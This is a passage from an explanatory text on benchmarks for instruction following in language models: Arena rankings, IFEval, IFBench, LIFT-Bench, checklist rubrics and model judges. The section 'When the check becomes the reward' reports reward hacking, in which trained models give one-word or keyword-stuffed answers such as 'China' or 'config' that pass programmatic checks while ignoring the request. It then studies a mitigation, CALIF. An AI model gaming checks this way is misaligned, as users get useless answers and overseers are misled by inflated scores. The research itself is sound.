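Arena has adopted some of the proposed reforms. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version, which should remove most of the luck. But Singh and colleagues also wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, as the site's capacity allows, and receive the results privately, so they can still choose the variant that voters like best.

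Arena's normal ranking now includes style control, which its *FAQ* lists as one reason for using Bradley–Terry. In August 2025 the site announced an exception for its search leaderboard, where style seemed to have different effects. A text rating in late 2026 therefore estimates how often a model would win if both answers had similar length and formatting.

Arena has also become a much bigger business. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June. If the customers include developers it ranks, Arena has a reason to keep them happy, although it also has a reason to protect its reputation for fairness.

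A model's rank now depends a lot on the task. In the week to 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first for building web pages and for agentic tasks, but only seventh for text, tied with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Voters may find strong models harder to tell apart in everyday chat than in web development, where a broken page is easy to see.

For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, Arena no longer relies on votes alone. A leaderboard launched in June 2026 uses signals from real sessions, such as whether users download the files, try again or correct the agent. One of its scores, "steerability", originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to do well, and one that followed the instruction the first time got no credit. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it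 can judge, so models now also get credit for following an instruction without being corrected.

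## Written constraints that a program can check

A win rate depends on how well an answer follows the instruction, but also on everything else that sways a voter. For some requirements, such as "at most 50 words", a program can determine whether the answer complies. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built entirely from such requirements.

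### IFEval

IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types. A constraint may set the language of the answer or the number of paragraphs, forbid certain words or commas, or require a fixed closing phrase, valid JSON or all lowercase letters. The researchers added random constraints to ordinary requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then edited every prompt by hand.

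A programmatic check for "Answer with at most 50 words" can be very short:

```python
import re

def at_most_n_words(answer, n=50):
    return len(re.findall(r"\w+", answer)) <= n
```

Even this check depends on a definition of "word" that the user didn't give. It splits words at apostrophes, so it counts "don't" as two. An answer with exactly 50 words by an ordinary count would fail if one of them was "don't".

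The check also covers only the word count. One IFEval prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered in fewer than 487 words. The sample answer, a single line with a name, a place and a year, would pass even if the name were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues score each answer in two ways. Strict scoring checks the answer as written, so an answer can fail for trivial reasons. For example, if an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break the match. Loose scoring also checks the answer with the asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and the last line removed, in every combination. The constraint counts as satisfied if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes.

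Loose scoring makes the opposite mistake and passes some answers that break a constraint. For example, a 53-word answer passes a 50-word limit if four of its words are the opening line "Sure, here it is:", which loose scoring ignores. The two methods gave similar results in practice. In late 2023, GPT-4 satisfied all the constraints in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

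### Most of the constraints, or all of them

IFEval reports both the share of constraints satisfied and the all-satisfied rate. For GPT-4 these were 83.6% and 76.9% under strict scoring, which is a small gap because no prompt has more than three constraints. The gap widens quickly with more constraints. If a model satisfies each constraint with probability $p$, independently of the others, it satisfies all $n$ of them with probability $p^n$. With ten constraints and $p = 0.95$,

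$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

so a model that satisfies 95% of the constraints gets only 60% of the answers completely right.

| Chance of satisfying each constraint | All 3 | All 10 | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 11% | about 0% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 2% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 47% |

Real failures are not independent. In Vasileva's test with eight constraints, the all-satisfied rate was 5.7%, far above the 0.08% that the formula gives for a 41% chance per constraint ($0.41^8$). This is presumably because the stronger models and the easier prompts produced most of the fully correct answers. The formula therefore tends to underestimate the all-satisfied rate, but the rate does fall as constraints are added.

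*ULTRABENCH* (Yun, Peng and Shang, 2025) uses an extreme number of constraints, with about 75 per prompt that a program can check and about five more, on matters such as tone and style, that a model judge assesses. The researchers derived constraints from the properties of real web pages, such as the number of sentences and the names mentioned. They also edited the pages, for example by adding section headings, so that more constraints would apply. A program then confirmed that each edited page satisfied all its checkable constraints, so every prompt has at least one answer that passes these checks.

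GPT-4.1 satisfied 80% of the checkable constraints, Llama 3.1 8B satisfied 72%, and Qwen3 8B satisfied 70%. No model ever satisfied all the constraints at once, however they were presented.

That zero is less informative than it looks. If failures are independent, a model that satisfies 80% of the constraints would get about one answer in 19 million fully correct, and the test has 1,293 prompts. Even at 95%, only about 2% of answers would be fully correct. The all-satisfied rate is therefore useful here only for models that almost never fail a constraint. It's also hard to imagine a user who needs all 75 constraints, since some set quotas for individual letters.

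The share of constraints satisfied is more useful in this test because it can show which ways of presenting the constraints help. Grouping related constraints in the prompt raised GPT-4.1's share from 80% to 84% and that of Tülu 3.1 8B, an open model, from 72% to 77%. Spreading the constraints over three turns lowered Tülu's share to 53%. In a separate experiment with shuffled constraints, three small models satisfied those near the end of the prompt more often, by a few percentage points at most.

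### New kinds of constraint

IFEval's checks are public, and developers can train on its 25 constraint types. By 2025, models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested whether this skill carries over to other constraints. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each, from 58 new types. Examples include writing every $N$th word in French and keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The requests come from real conversations that had not been released.

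GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, learning its particular constraints instead of a general skill. But the researchers also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so part of the drop must come from difficulty. Keeping to a set ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, even for a model trained on neither.

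One of their training experiments separates the two explanations better. They trained a model on the same types of constraint as in IFEval but with different numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test's own range. Only the numbers differed, so the model had partly learned the range it was trained on.

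### Constraints on part of an answer

IFEval and IFBench apply every constraint to the whole answer. Users often want something more local, such as a summary in plain language followed by a technical appendix. LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, released in October 2026, covers such requests. Each of its structured tasks gives the model a topic and an outline, and attaches constraints to particular sections. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section has to be in German, describe the first official tournament and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. (The German word is "Turnier", so the constraints are compatible but a bit contrived.)

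In LIFT-Bench, programs check the language and the word count. A model judge, Gemma 4 31B, checks the content and is given only the relevant section. A short answer that satisfies only the formatting constraints therefore gets a low score, unlike in IFEval. LIFT-Bench also has "flat" tasks without an outline, in which all constraints apply to the whole answer.

The score is a weighted share of constraints satisfied. The table gives results for eight of the 17 models.

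| | Structured tasks | Long documents with the most constraints | Flat tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

Models have nearly solved the structured tasks by this measure, and IFEval as well. The share of documents that satisfy every constraint would leave more room for improvement. At 0.96 per constraint, a document with 20 constraints would satisfy all of them only about 44% of the time if failures were independent. The 17 models don't include the newest ones from Arena's November ranking, such as Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. The IFBench scores below 50% date from mid-2025 and are weak evidence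 about current models.

The flat tasks look much harder, even though they have far fewer constraints. When Goldstein and colleagues compared flat and structured tasks with at most ten constraints, all but one of the models they compared still did significantly worse on the flat ones. Oddly, though, GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, ties with GPT-5.5 on flat tasks and beats both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so something other than skill may be affecting these scores. One possibility is conflicting constraints, because the program that generates the tasks does not compare a task's constraints with one another. For example, an answer can't be entirely in capitals and also contain working Python code.

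The judge is a further source of error. Human annotators labelled 305 of its cases and found 78 violations. The judge, which was shown only the relevant section, had caught 33 of these and wrongly rejected 6 of the 227 valid cases, so the content scores are probably too high. It caught only 10 of the violations when shown the whole document.

### The quality of answers that comply

A program that looks for commas will pass a comma-free answer that is much worse than the model's usual one. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, measured how much worse. They took 40 ordinary questions, such as how vaccines work, and added bans such as "Do not use any commas in your response". They tried eight bans on each of seven models. The paper lists compliance for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which obeyed the bans 94% and 96% of the time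 on average. (Llama obeyed the ban on colons only 66% of the time.)

GPT-4o then compared each restricted answer with an unrestricted answer to the same question, shown in random order, and scored both from 1 to 10 for how thoroughly they covered the topic. The restricted answers scored 17% lower for Mistral 7B, 26% lower for Llama 3.1 8B and 48% lower for Qwen 2.5 7B, with the other four models in between. Ten people with scientific training made 960 such comparisons for these three models and found losses of 17%, 27% and 47%, respectively.

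In another test, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in the unrestricted answers to eight questions and found only about half of them in the restricted versions. Some bans unrelated to the content were just as harmful. When the researchers told Qwen to leave out openers such as "Certainly!", its answers shrank from 448 to 113 words.

The models kept between 59% and 96% of the original length when they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer under the ban, compared with 13% to 52% when they saw the ban from the start. The researchers call this gap a failure of planning. Their base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, showed only small and inconsistent losses, although their ordinary answers were less thorough, so there was less to lose.

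The human raters also scored the restricted answers 6% to 22% lower for correctness. This is harder to excuse than the loss of thoroughness, because a person who asks for gradient descent "in simple terms" may be happy with half as many claims.

The measured loss also depends on the scoring method. It was 3.5% when a judge scored Llama's answers one at a time and 23.4% when the same judge saw both answers side by side. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that scoring answers separately misses most of the loss. That is plausible, because a short answer can seem complete until one sees a longer one. But side-by-side scoring can exaggerate a difference through contrast, as it may have done with LCTGen's traffic scenes. The judge also used somewhat different criteria in the two tests. The true loss is probably between the two figures.

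None of these seven models is a leading model in late 2026, but newer models have the same problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how well frontier models' IFBench answers met the underlying request, on a scale of 1 to 10. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to score lower on quality. Every model tested both with and without constraints did well without them, and those with the highest constraint scores lost the most quality when the constraints were added.

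In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a detailed explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2.00. IFBench counts the second answer as a success. Some constraints, such as a ban on repeating words, make a worse answer unavoidable, but an answer with five numbers can still include a detailed explanation.

This matters for anyone who chooses a model by its IFBench score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis includes IFBench in its list of benchmarks, *All evaluations*, and according to Yoon and colleagues, the firm assesses instruction following by constraint scores alone.

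### When the check becomes the reward

Developers also use programmatic checks to train models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the checks score them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The reward is usually the share of constraints that an answer satisfies. This reward doesn't measure how well the answer handles the request itself, so the model can raise it by neglecting the request, which is a form of reward hacking.

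Very short answers are often the easiest way to pass a program's check. Suppose the constraint is a ban, and each sentence independently has a 2% chance of breaking it. An answer with 40 sentences passes 45% of the time ($0.98^{40}$), while an answer with one sentence passes 98% of the time. If the constraint is a minimum length, a model can pass by padding its answer.

When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B in this way, its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. One of their over-trained models was asked to solve a maths problem about the price of flowers in at least 972 words, with several keywords and at least six highlighted passages. It repeated the keywords in bold, over and over, and never solved the problem.

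They then added a second model to score the general quality of each answer. Among answers that satisfied at least one constraint, those with a high quality score earned a bonus and the others a penalty. This brought the AlpacaEval win rate back to 31.6%, but the IFBench score was only 30%, so most of the gain there had disappeared, although this model had also trained for fewer steps than usual.

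Goldstein and colleagues observed the reward hacking develop as they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on IFTrain, the training constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues had published. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times. The model answered only "China" and received the full reward.

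When the same model was trained on tasks like those in LIFT-Bench, it kept writing answers of about 400 to 500 words, because most of the reward for those tasks depends on content. Its LIFT-Bench score rose from 0.42 to 0.82. But the test tasks come from the same generator as the training tasks, and its scores on two outside benchmarks rose by less than one percentage point. Training on IFTrain lowered those two scores by one to two points. The difference in answer length between the two training runs is much stronger evidence than these small changes on the outside benchmarks.

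Training a model on constraints that require judgment, such as tone, doesn't always preserve its ability to satisfy them. Yun and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on pairs of answers that they had ranked by a combination of checkable and judged constraints. The share of checkable constraints the model satisfied rose from 71% to 73%, but the share of judged constraints it satisfied fell from 83% to 54%.

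### Measuring and correcting the hack

Yoon and colleagues ran the most detailed study of this kind of reward hacking. They began with OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three before-and-after pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the constraint checks may not be the only cause of the worse answers.

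The researchers therefore trained models themselves, on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. They used Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without written-out reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. Averaged over these five settings, training on the checks alone raised the all-satisfied rate on IFBench (with loose scoring) from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality, as scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

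Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where the original model had already passed the checks, so the lower scores are not only a result of the trained models beginning to obey constraints that make good answers difficult. One of these prompts was a request to say what a piece of code does without repeating any word more than five times. Both models' answers passed the check, but the original model explained the code and scored 7 for quality, while the trained model answered "config" and scored 1.

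To find out what the reward was missing, Yoon and colleagues started from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and an answer $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x).$$

The first factor on the right depends on whether the answer satisfies the constraints, which the checks cover. The second is how likely the answer would be as a response to the request alone, which the reward does not include. This second factor is very small when the request is to explain some code and the answer is "Config".

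A language model can estimate the second factor because it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word). The researchers use the average logarithm of these probabilities, $\ell$, always computed with the model as it was before training. For Qwen3 1.7B, $\ell$ averaged −1.50 before training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% per token. After training on the checks alone, it was −5.91, or about 0.3%.

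Adding this likelihood to the reward as a correction created a new hack, in which the model wrote long, repetitive answers because repetitive text is easy to predict. The average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell to 1.91, even lower than with the checks alone.

Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, instead rewards likelihoods within a range. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The researchers calculate $\ell$ for both answers, as responses to the request alone, and use the two values as a lower limit $\ell_0$ and an upper limit $\ell_1$. If $v$ is the share of constraints satisfied, the reward is

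$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \text{ or } v = 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.9, and three answers satisfy every constraint. A one-word answer with $\ell = -6$ gets 1, a proper explanation with $\ell = -1.2$ gets 1.1, and a phrase repeated a hundred times with $\ell = -0.3$ gets 0. The explanation scores only 0.1 more than the one-word answer, but training compares answers to the same prompt with one another, so that difference can decide which of them becomes more likely, especially when all of them pass.

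The results for Qwen3 1.7B show what each part of the reward does:

| Qwen3 1.7B | All constraints satisfied | Quality (1–10) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks plus likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
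| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower limit, the answers become very short, and without the upper limit they grow longer and somewhat worse. A penalty for moving away from the original model is a more common precaution, but it worked less well. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve quality, the all-satisfied rate was only 23.0%.

Over all five settings, CALIF raised the all-satisfied rate from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality at 4.59. This increase is less than half of the gain from training on the checks alone, but some of that larger gain came from useless answers like "config". GPT-5.6 Sol also compared the answers from the two training methods side by side, in both orders. CALIF's answers won 1,065 comparisons, lost 222 and tied 213, a preference rate of 78%.

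All of these quality scores come from model judges, so a study with human raters would make the result more convincing. CALIF also sets its standard by what the original model would have written. If that model misinterpreted the request, an answer with the same error would probably still earn the bonus. CALIF mostly stops the answers from getting worse, and a quality score of 4.59 out of 10 is not high.

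Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the likelihood range with a bonus for answers that a larger model, Qwen3 30B, rated above average. For Tülu, this gave slightly higher quality scores than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but a lower all-satisfied rate (26.9% against 29.8%), and it requires running a second model throughout training. The quality comparison favours this bonus, because Qwen3 30B used the same grading prompt in training as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the evaluation.

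The best evidence that CALIF improves more than the score on the checks comes from three benchmarks whose requirements need a judge, such as whether the answer is useful and fits the situation. CALIF improved 40 of 45 scores on these benchmarks over the original models, while training on the checks alone improved only 14.

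## Checklists, rubrics and the models that grade them

A program that counts words can't check whether a letter is polite or a summary covers the main points. For such requirements, researchers usually split the instruction into yes/no questions and have a model judge answer each one. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) has 2,250 questions for 500 instructions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. It is split into eight questions, including whether every review is just one sentence long, and the answer to that question is "no" if even one review has two sentences. The score, called the "decomposed requirements following ratio", is the share of constraints satisfied across all instructions.

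Narrow questions make it easier for people to agree. Three experts graded five models' answers to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. From both sets of grades, Qin and colleagues worked out which of two answers each expert ranked higher. They measured agreement with kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}},$$

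which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.28 for the overall scores and 0.53 for the questions. The experts had already read every answer once when they reached the questions, which may explain a little of the improvement.

Splitting an instruction into questions doesn't remove all of its vagueness. "Make a questionnaire to help hotel guests write hotel reviews" becomes three questions. One asks whether the questionnaire is helpful, and the researchers concede that people disagree about what "helpful" means. They avoided such words when writing the harder half of their instructions, which makes the scores more reliable but the instructions less like those people type.

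### What a checklist leaves out

The tenant's request from the discussion of chat models, "help me tell my landlord that the heating is broken again, without sounding rude", could become four questions:

1. Is the answer a message to the landlord?
2. Does it say that the heating is broken?
3. Does it mention that this has happened before?
4. Is it polite?

The message "Hello! The heating has broken again. Have a lovely weekend!" gets a yes on all four questions, but it doesn't ask for a repair. An evaluator could add a fifth question about that, but the tenant never mentioned a repair and might only want a written record for a dispute. The list also omits how firm the message should be and whether it is a text message or a formal letter. The evaluator has to guess these things or ignore them. Qin and colleagues mostly ignore them, and say that their evaluation centres on the explicit intentions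 in an instruction.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, reduced the guessing about what a requester wants by having the same person write each request and its rubric. Their benchmark has 1,645 conversations, with up to 20 criteria per rubric. Like Arena's voters, these writers know what they wanted from their own requests. But the researchers avoided requests with ambiguous intentions, where this knowledge would help most.

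The test was also meant to exclude factual accuracy. One rubric, for a list of hikes in the Ozarks, has seven questions, which cover the number of hikes, the formatting of the trail names, the order from shortest to longest, and whether each section ends with the walking time in the right format. None checks whether the times are correct. An answer with invented times in the right order would pass, even though hikers who relied on it could be caught out after dark.

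Models can also write rubrics. He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick on thousands of expert rubrics, then compared its criteria for new requests with those of experts. Training raised its F1 score from 0.64 to 0.79. This score combines precision (the share of the model's criteria that an expert also listed) and recall (the share of the expert's criteria that the model found), so the model gets no credit for including something the experts overlooked.

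### Background and priorities

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with simple requests and adds one constraint at each level, up to five. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. The judge sees every version of the instruction, which makes it easier to identify each added constraint. The paper reports the share of constraints satisfied, the share of responses that satisfy all of them, and the number of levels a model passes in a row. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each passed about three consecutive levels.

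One type of constraint in FollowBench fits this method badly. In one example, FollowBench adds "I have a small child at home" to a question about how to be more productive while working from home. The added sentence changes which advice is useful but doesn't state a requirement that an answer can meet or break, so the judge has to work out how the advice should change.

A checklist also gives a missing heading the same weight as a missing answer. *CFBench*, a set of 1,000 Chinese instructions, therefore divides requirements into primary and secondary ones. If an answer satisfies every primary requirement and a share $A$ of the secondary ones, its score is

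$$0.5 + 0.5A,$$

and it passes if the score is above 0.8. An answer that misses any primary requirement fails.

In the benchmark's example, the user asks for an introduction to two versions of the language model Llama, with numbered points and limits on the number of words and sentences. The content is the primary requirement and the other three are secondary. An answer that misses one secondary requirement scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83 and passes. An answer that gets the content wrong but meets the other three requirements fails. The ordinary share of requirements met doesn't distinguish these answers, since it is 75% for both.

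On the harder half of the instructions, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, satisfied 86% of the constraints on average. It satisfied all of them in 52% of its answers, and 67% of its answers passed under the priority rule. About 15% of its answers therefore missed only minor constraints.

The 0.8 threshold comes from user feedback about how much people tolerate, but it works a bit oddly for short lists. An answer can pass if it misses one secondary requirement out of three, but fails if it misses one out of two. Annotators also decide which requirements are primary, and they may not choose the one the user cares about most, such as a word limit for text that has to fit on a sign.

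### How often the judges are right

Qin and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 89% of the questions, while crowd workers agreed with the experts on 84%. These rates mean little without the share of requirements that the answers satisfied. Grading 50 instructions cost $19 with GPT-4 and $1,416 with the experts.

*MCJudgeBench*, from May 2026, reports both numbers. It has 141 instructions from InFoBench and another benchmark, ComplexBench. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the answers, and people labelled 653 constraints: 555 satisfied, 33 partly satisfied and 65 violated. The researchers tested seven models as judges, four of them both with and without reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 86%. Always answering "satisfied" would be correct for 555 of the 653 constraints, or 85%. Only three of the 11 judge settings did better, and by less than one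 percentage point.

The judges did detect some violations, though. Their F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, were between 0.44 and 0.64, compared with 0.31 for always answering "satisfied". Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the highest average F1, although its accuracy was only 83%. "Partly satisfied" was the hardest label by far, and most judges labelled such constraints "satisfied" more often than "partly satisfied".

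*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, March 2026) is a larger test. It uses 842 instructions, including conversations with several turns, from real applications and 14 existing benchmarks, with 6,011 answers from 16 models. Programs labelled the constraints where scripts existed. For the rest, two students judged each answer independently and discussed any disagreement with an inspector until they reached a consensus. The answers satisfied about 75% of the constraints.

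The table shows F1 separately for satisfied and violated constraints. The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge's ranking of the answers to an instruction is identical to the ranking from human labels and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

| Judge | F1, satisfied | F1, violated | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
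| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

A judge that always answered "satisfied" would score about 0.85 in the first column and 0 in the second, so the first column is of little use for assessing Qwen3 32B. The row for people gives the scores of a second group who relabelled the answers by the same procedure. They scored only 0.74 on violations, which suggests that part of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and a perfect score is due to the labels or the questions.

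Splitting an instruction into separate constraints helps model judges as well as human ones. GPT-5 mini's ranking correlation was 0.52 when it judged each constraint and 0.46 when it compared whole answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 0.40 and 0.29. Taking the majority of five verdicts can also help. It raised the correlation for GLM-4.6, another open model, from 0.42 to 0.48.

Model judges did best on constraints about numbers and format, many of which a program could check anyway. They did worst on style and on situation, the type that includes the small child at home. Ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain this, because the judges also fell furthest behind people on these types. Wen and colleagues also found that judges ranked answers less well when the answers came from stronger models or the instructions had more constraints. Judging may therefore get harder as the tested models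 improve.

### Harmless changes

A good judge should give the same verdict when an answer changes in ways that don't matter. *MCJudgeBench* tests this by having a model rephrase answers slightly or reorder independent sentences. For example, "Sunlight glows on a still pond" became "Sunlight shimmers on a tranquil pond". People checked the 282 rewrites and kept the 201 in which every constraint had the same label as before. The judges changed their verdicts on 3.6% to 7.5% of the constraints.

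Changes to the judge's prompt, such as reordering the constraints, altered between 2.9% and 10.5% of the verdicts. The researchers also ran each judge five times on identical input, with random sampling on. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning gave differing verdicts on 2.9% of the constraints, and Llama 3.2 3B on 35%. The verdicts that changed most when the wording changed were often about whether an answer was faithful to a source text or factually plausible.

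For most judges, these changes corrected wrong verdicts about as often as they made right ones wrong. They are therefore more like noise than bias, and should largely average out in a score based on thousands of constraints. They matter more when judging a single answer. Stability alone is also worth little, because a judge that always answered "satisfied" would be perfectly stable.

### Current scores, and three judges

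*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-part benchmark, released in November 2026. Programs grade the first part, in which users state one to three constraints from IFBench at different points in a conversation and the final answer must satisfy all of them. The second part has 1,471 tasks modelled on those in AdvancedIF, with a median of six rubric items per task. Programs check about a fifth of these items and a judge checks the rest.

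In one judged task, the model plays a social media adviser whose knowledge ends in early 2023 and who must admit this when asked about later trends. When the user asked what was popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro offered the "absolute latest playbook" and failed the item requiring that admission. A program could hardly have detected the problem, because the answer had the right tone, hashtags and emoji.

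The table gives the share of tasks in which a model satisfied every constraint, for six of the 14 models. The last three columns give different judges' scores for the same answers.

| | Program-checked tasks | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
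| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8% | 67.6% | 60.9% | 63.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.2% | 61.5% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.8% | 55.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% |
| Average of all 14 | 25.1% | 68.1% | 61.2% | 64.3% |

The 14 models tested don't include the newest ones. They satisfied 37.5% of the individual constraints in the program-checked tasks and 90.6% of the rubric items. IFBench's designers chose its constraints to be difficult, so this gap doesn't mean that models are generally better at tone than at format. Lengthening the conversation from four to ten turns made no detectable difference, but each added constraint lowered the share of tasks passed.

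Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points, more than the gap between many models ranked next to each other, so a score of 73% from one judge isn't comparable with 70% from another. The three judges still ranked the 14 models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97, but they agreed much less on single items. Any two gave the same verdict on 93% to 95% of the judged items, but most items pass, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64.

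Xu and colleagues checked whether GPT-OSS 120B favours its own answers and found no clear sign of it. The same comparison shows more signs of bias in Claude Opus 4.6, which scored its own answers and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 8 points higher than the other two judges did on average. The mean difference across all 14 models was about 5 points. Opus 4.6 was also the only judge to place Sonnet 4.6 above the Gemini models.

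This could be a preference for familiar answers. But Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rubric items, so it and Sonnet 4.6 may interpret them the same way. The researchers also kept a judged task only if Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied the whole rubric in at least one of up to eight attempts, which excludes any tasks that only other models can do. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on these tasks, only 1.6 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge, is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model.

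### Correcting a judge's errors

Suppose a model truly satisfies a share $p$ of its constraints. The judge accepts a share $a$ of the satisfied constraints and a share $b$ of the violated ones, so it reports

$$q = pa + (1-p)b.$$

Suppose the judge accepts a satisfied constraint with probability $a$ = 95% and a violated one with probability $b$ = 20%. For a model that satisfies 80% of constraints, the measured rate is 0.76 + 0.04 = 80%. This is correct only because the errors cancel, since out of 100 constraints the judge wrongly rejects 4 and wrongly accepts 4. For a model that satisfies 95%, the measured rate is 0.9025 + 0.01 = 91.25%, so the true difference of 15 points shrinks to 11.25. In general, the judge multiplies every difference by $a - b$, here 0.75, which makes models look more alike than they are.

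The all-satisfied rate falls further. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of satisfied constraints and its errors are independent, a perfect answer to a request with seven constraints passes only $0.95^7 \approx 70\%$ of the time. In AdvancedIF, GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single-turn requests, which have seven criteria on average. Its judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, must therefore reject fewer satisfied constraints than the judge in this example, or concentrate its errors in a few answers.

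If $a$ and $b$ are known, the formula can be reversed:

$$p = \frac{q - b}{a - b}.$$

For the stronger model this gives (0.9125 − 0.20)/0.75 = 0.95, the true share. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is using the results of an imperfect test.

Estimating $a$ and $b$ requires human labels. Suppose people label 400 random constraints from the stronger model's answers, without seeing the judge's verdicts. About 380 will be satisfied and only 20 violated, so the estimate of $b$ depends on 20 cases. If the judge accepts 4 of them, $b$ could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. The corrected score then has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is worse than the margin of about 2.1 points from using the 400 human labels alone.

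It is better to choose the labels by the judge's verdict, for example 200 constraints that it accepted and 200 that it rejected. In this example, the judge rejects 8.75% of all constraints, and more than half of those rejections are mistakes (4.75 out of 8.75). Among the constraints it accepts, only about 1% are violated. People can estimate both shares, and the corrected score is

$$p = 0.9125 \times 0.989 + 0.0875 \times 0.543 \approx 0.95.$$

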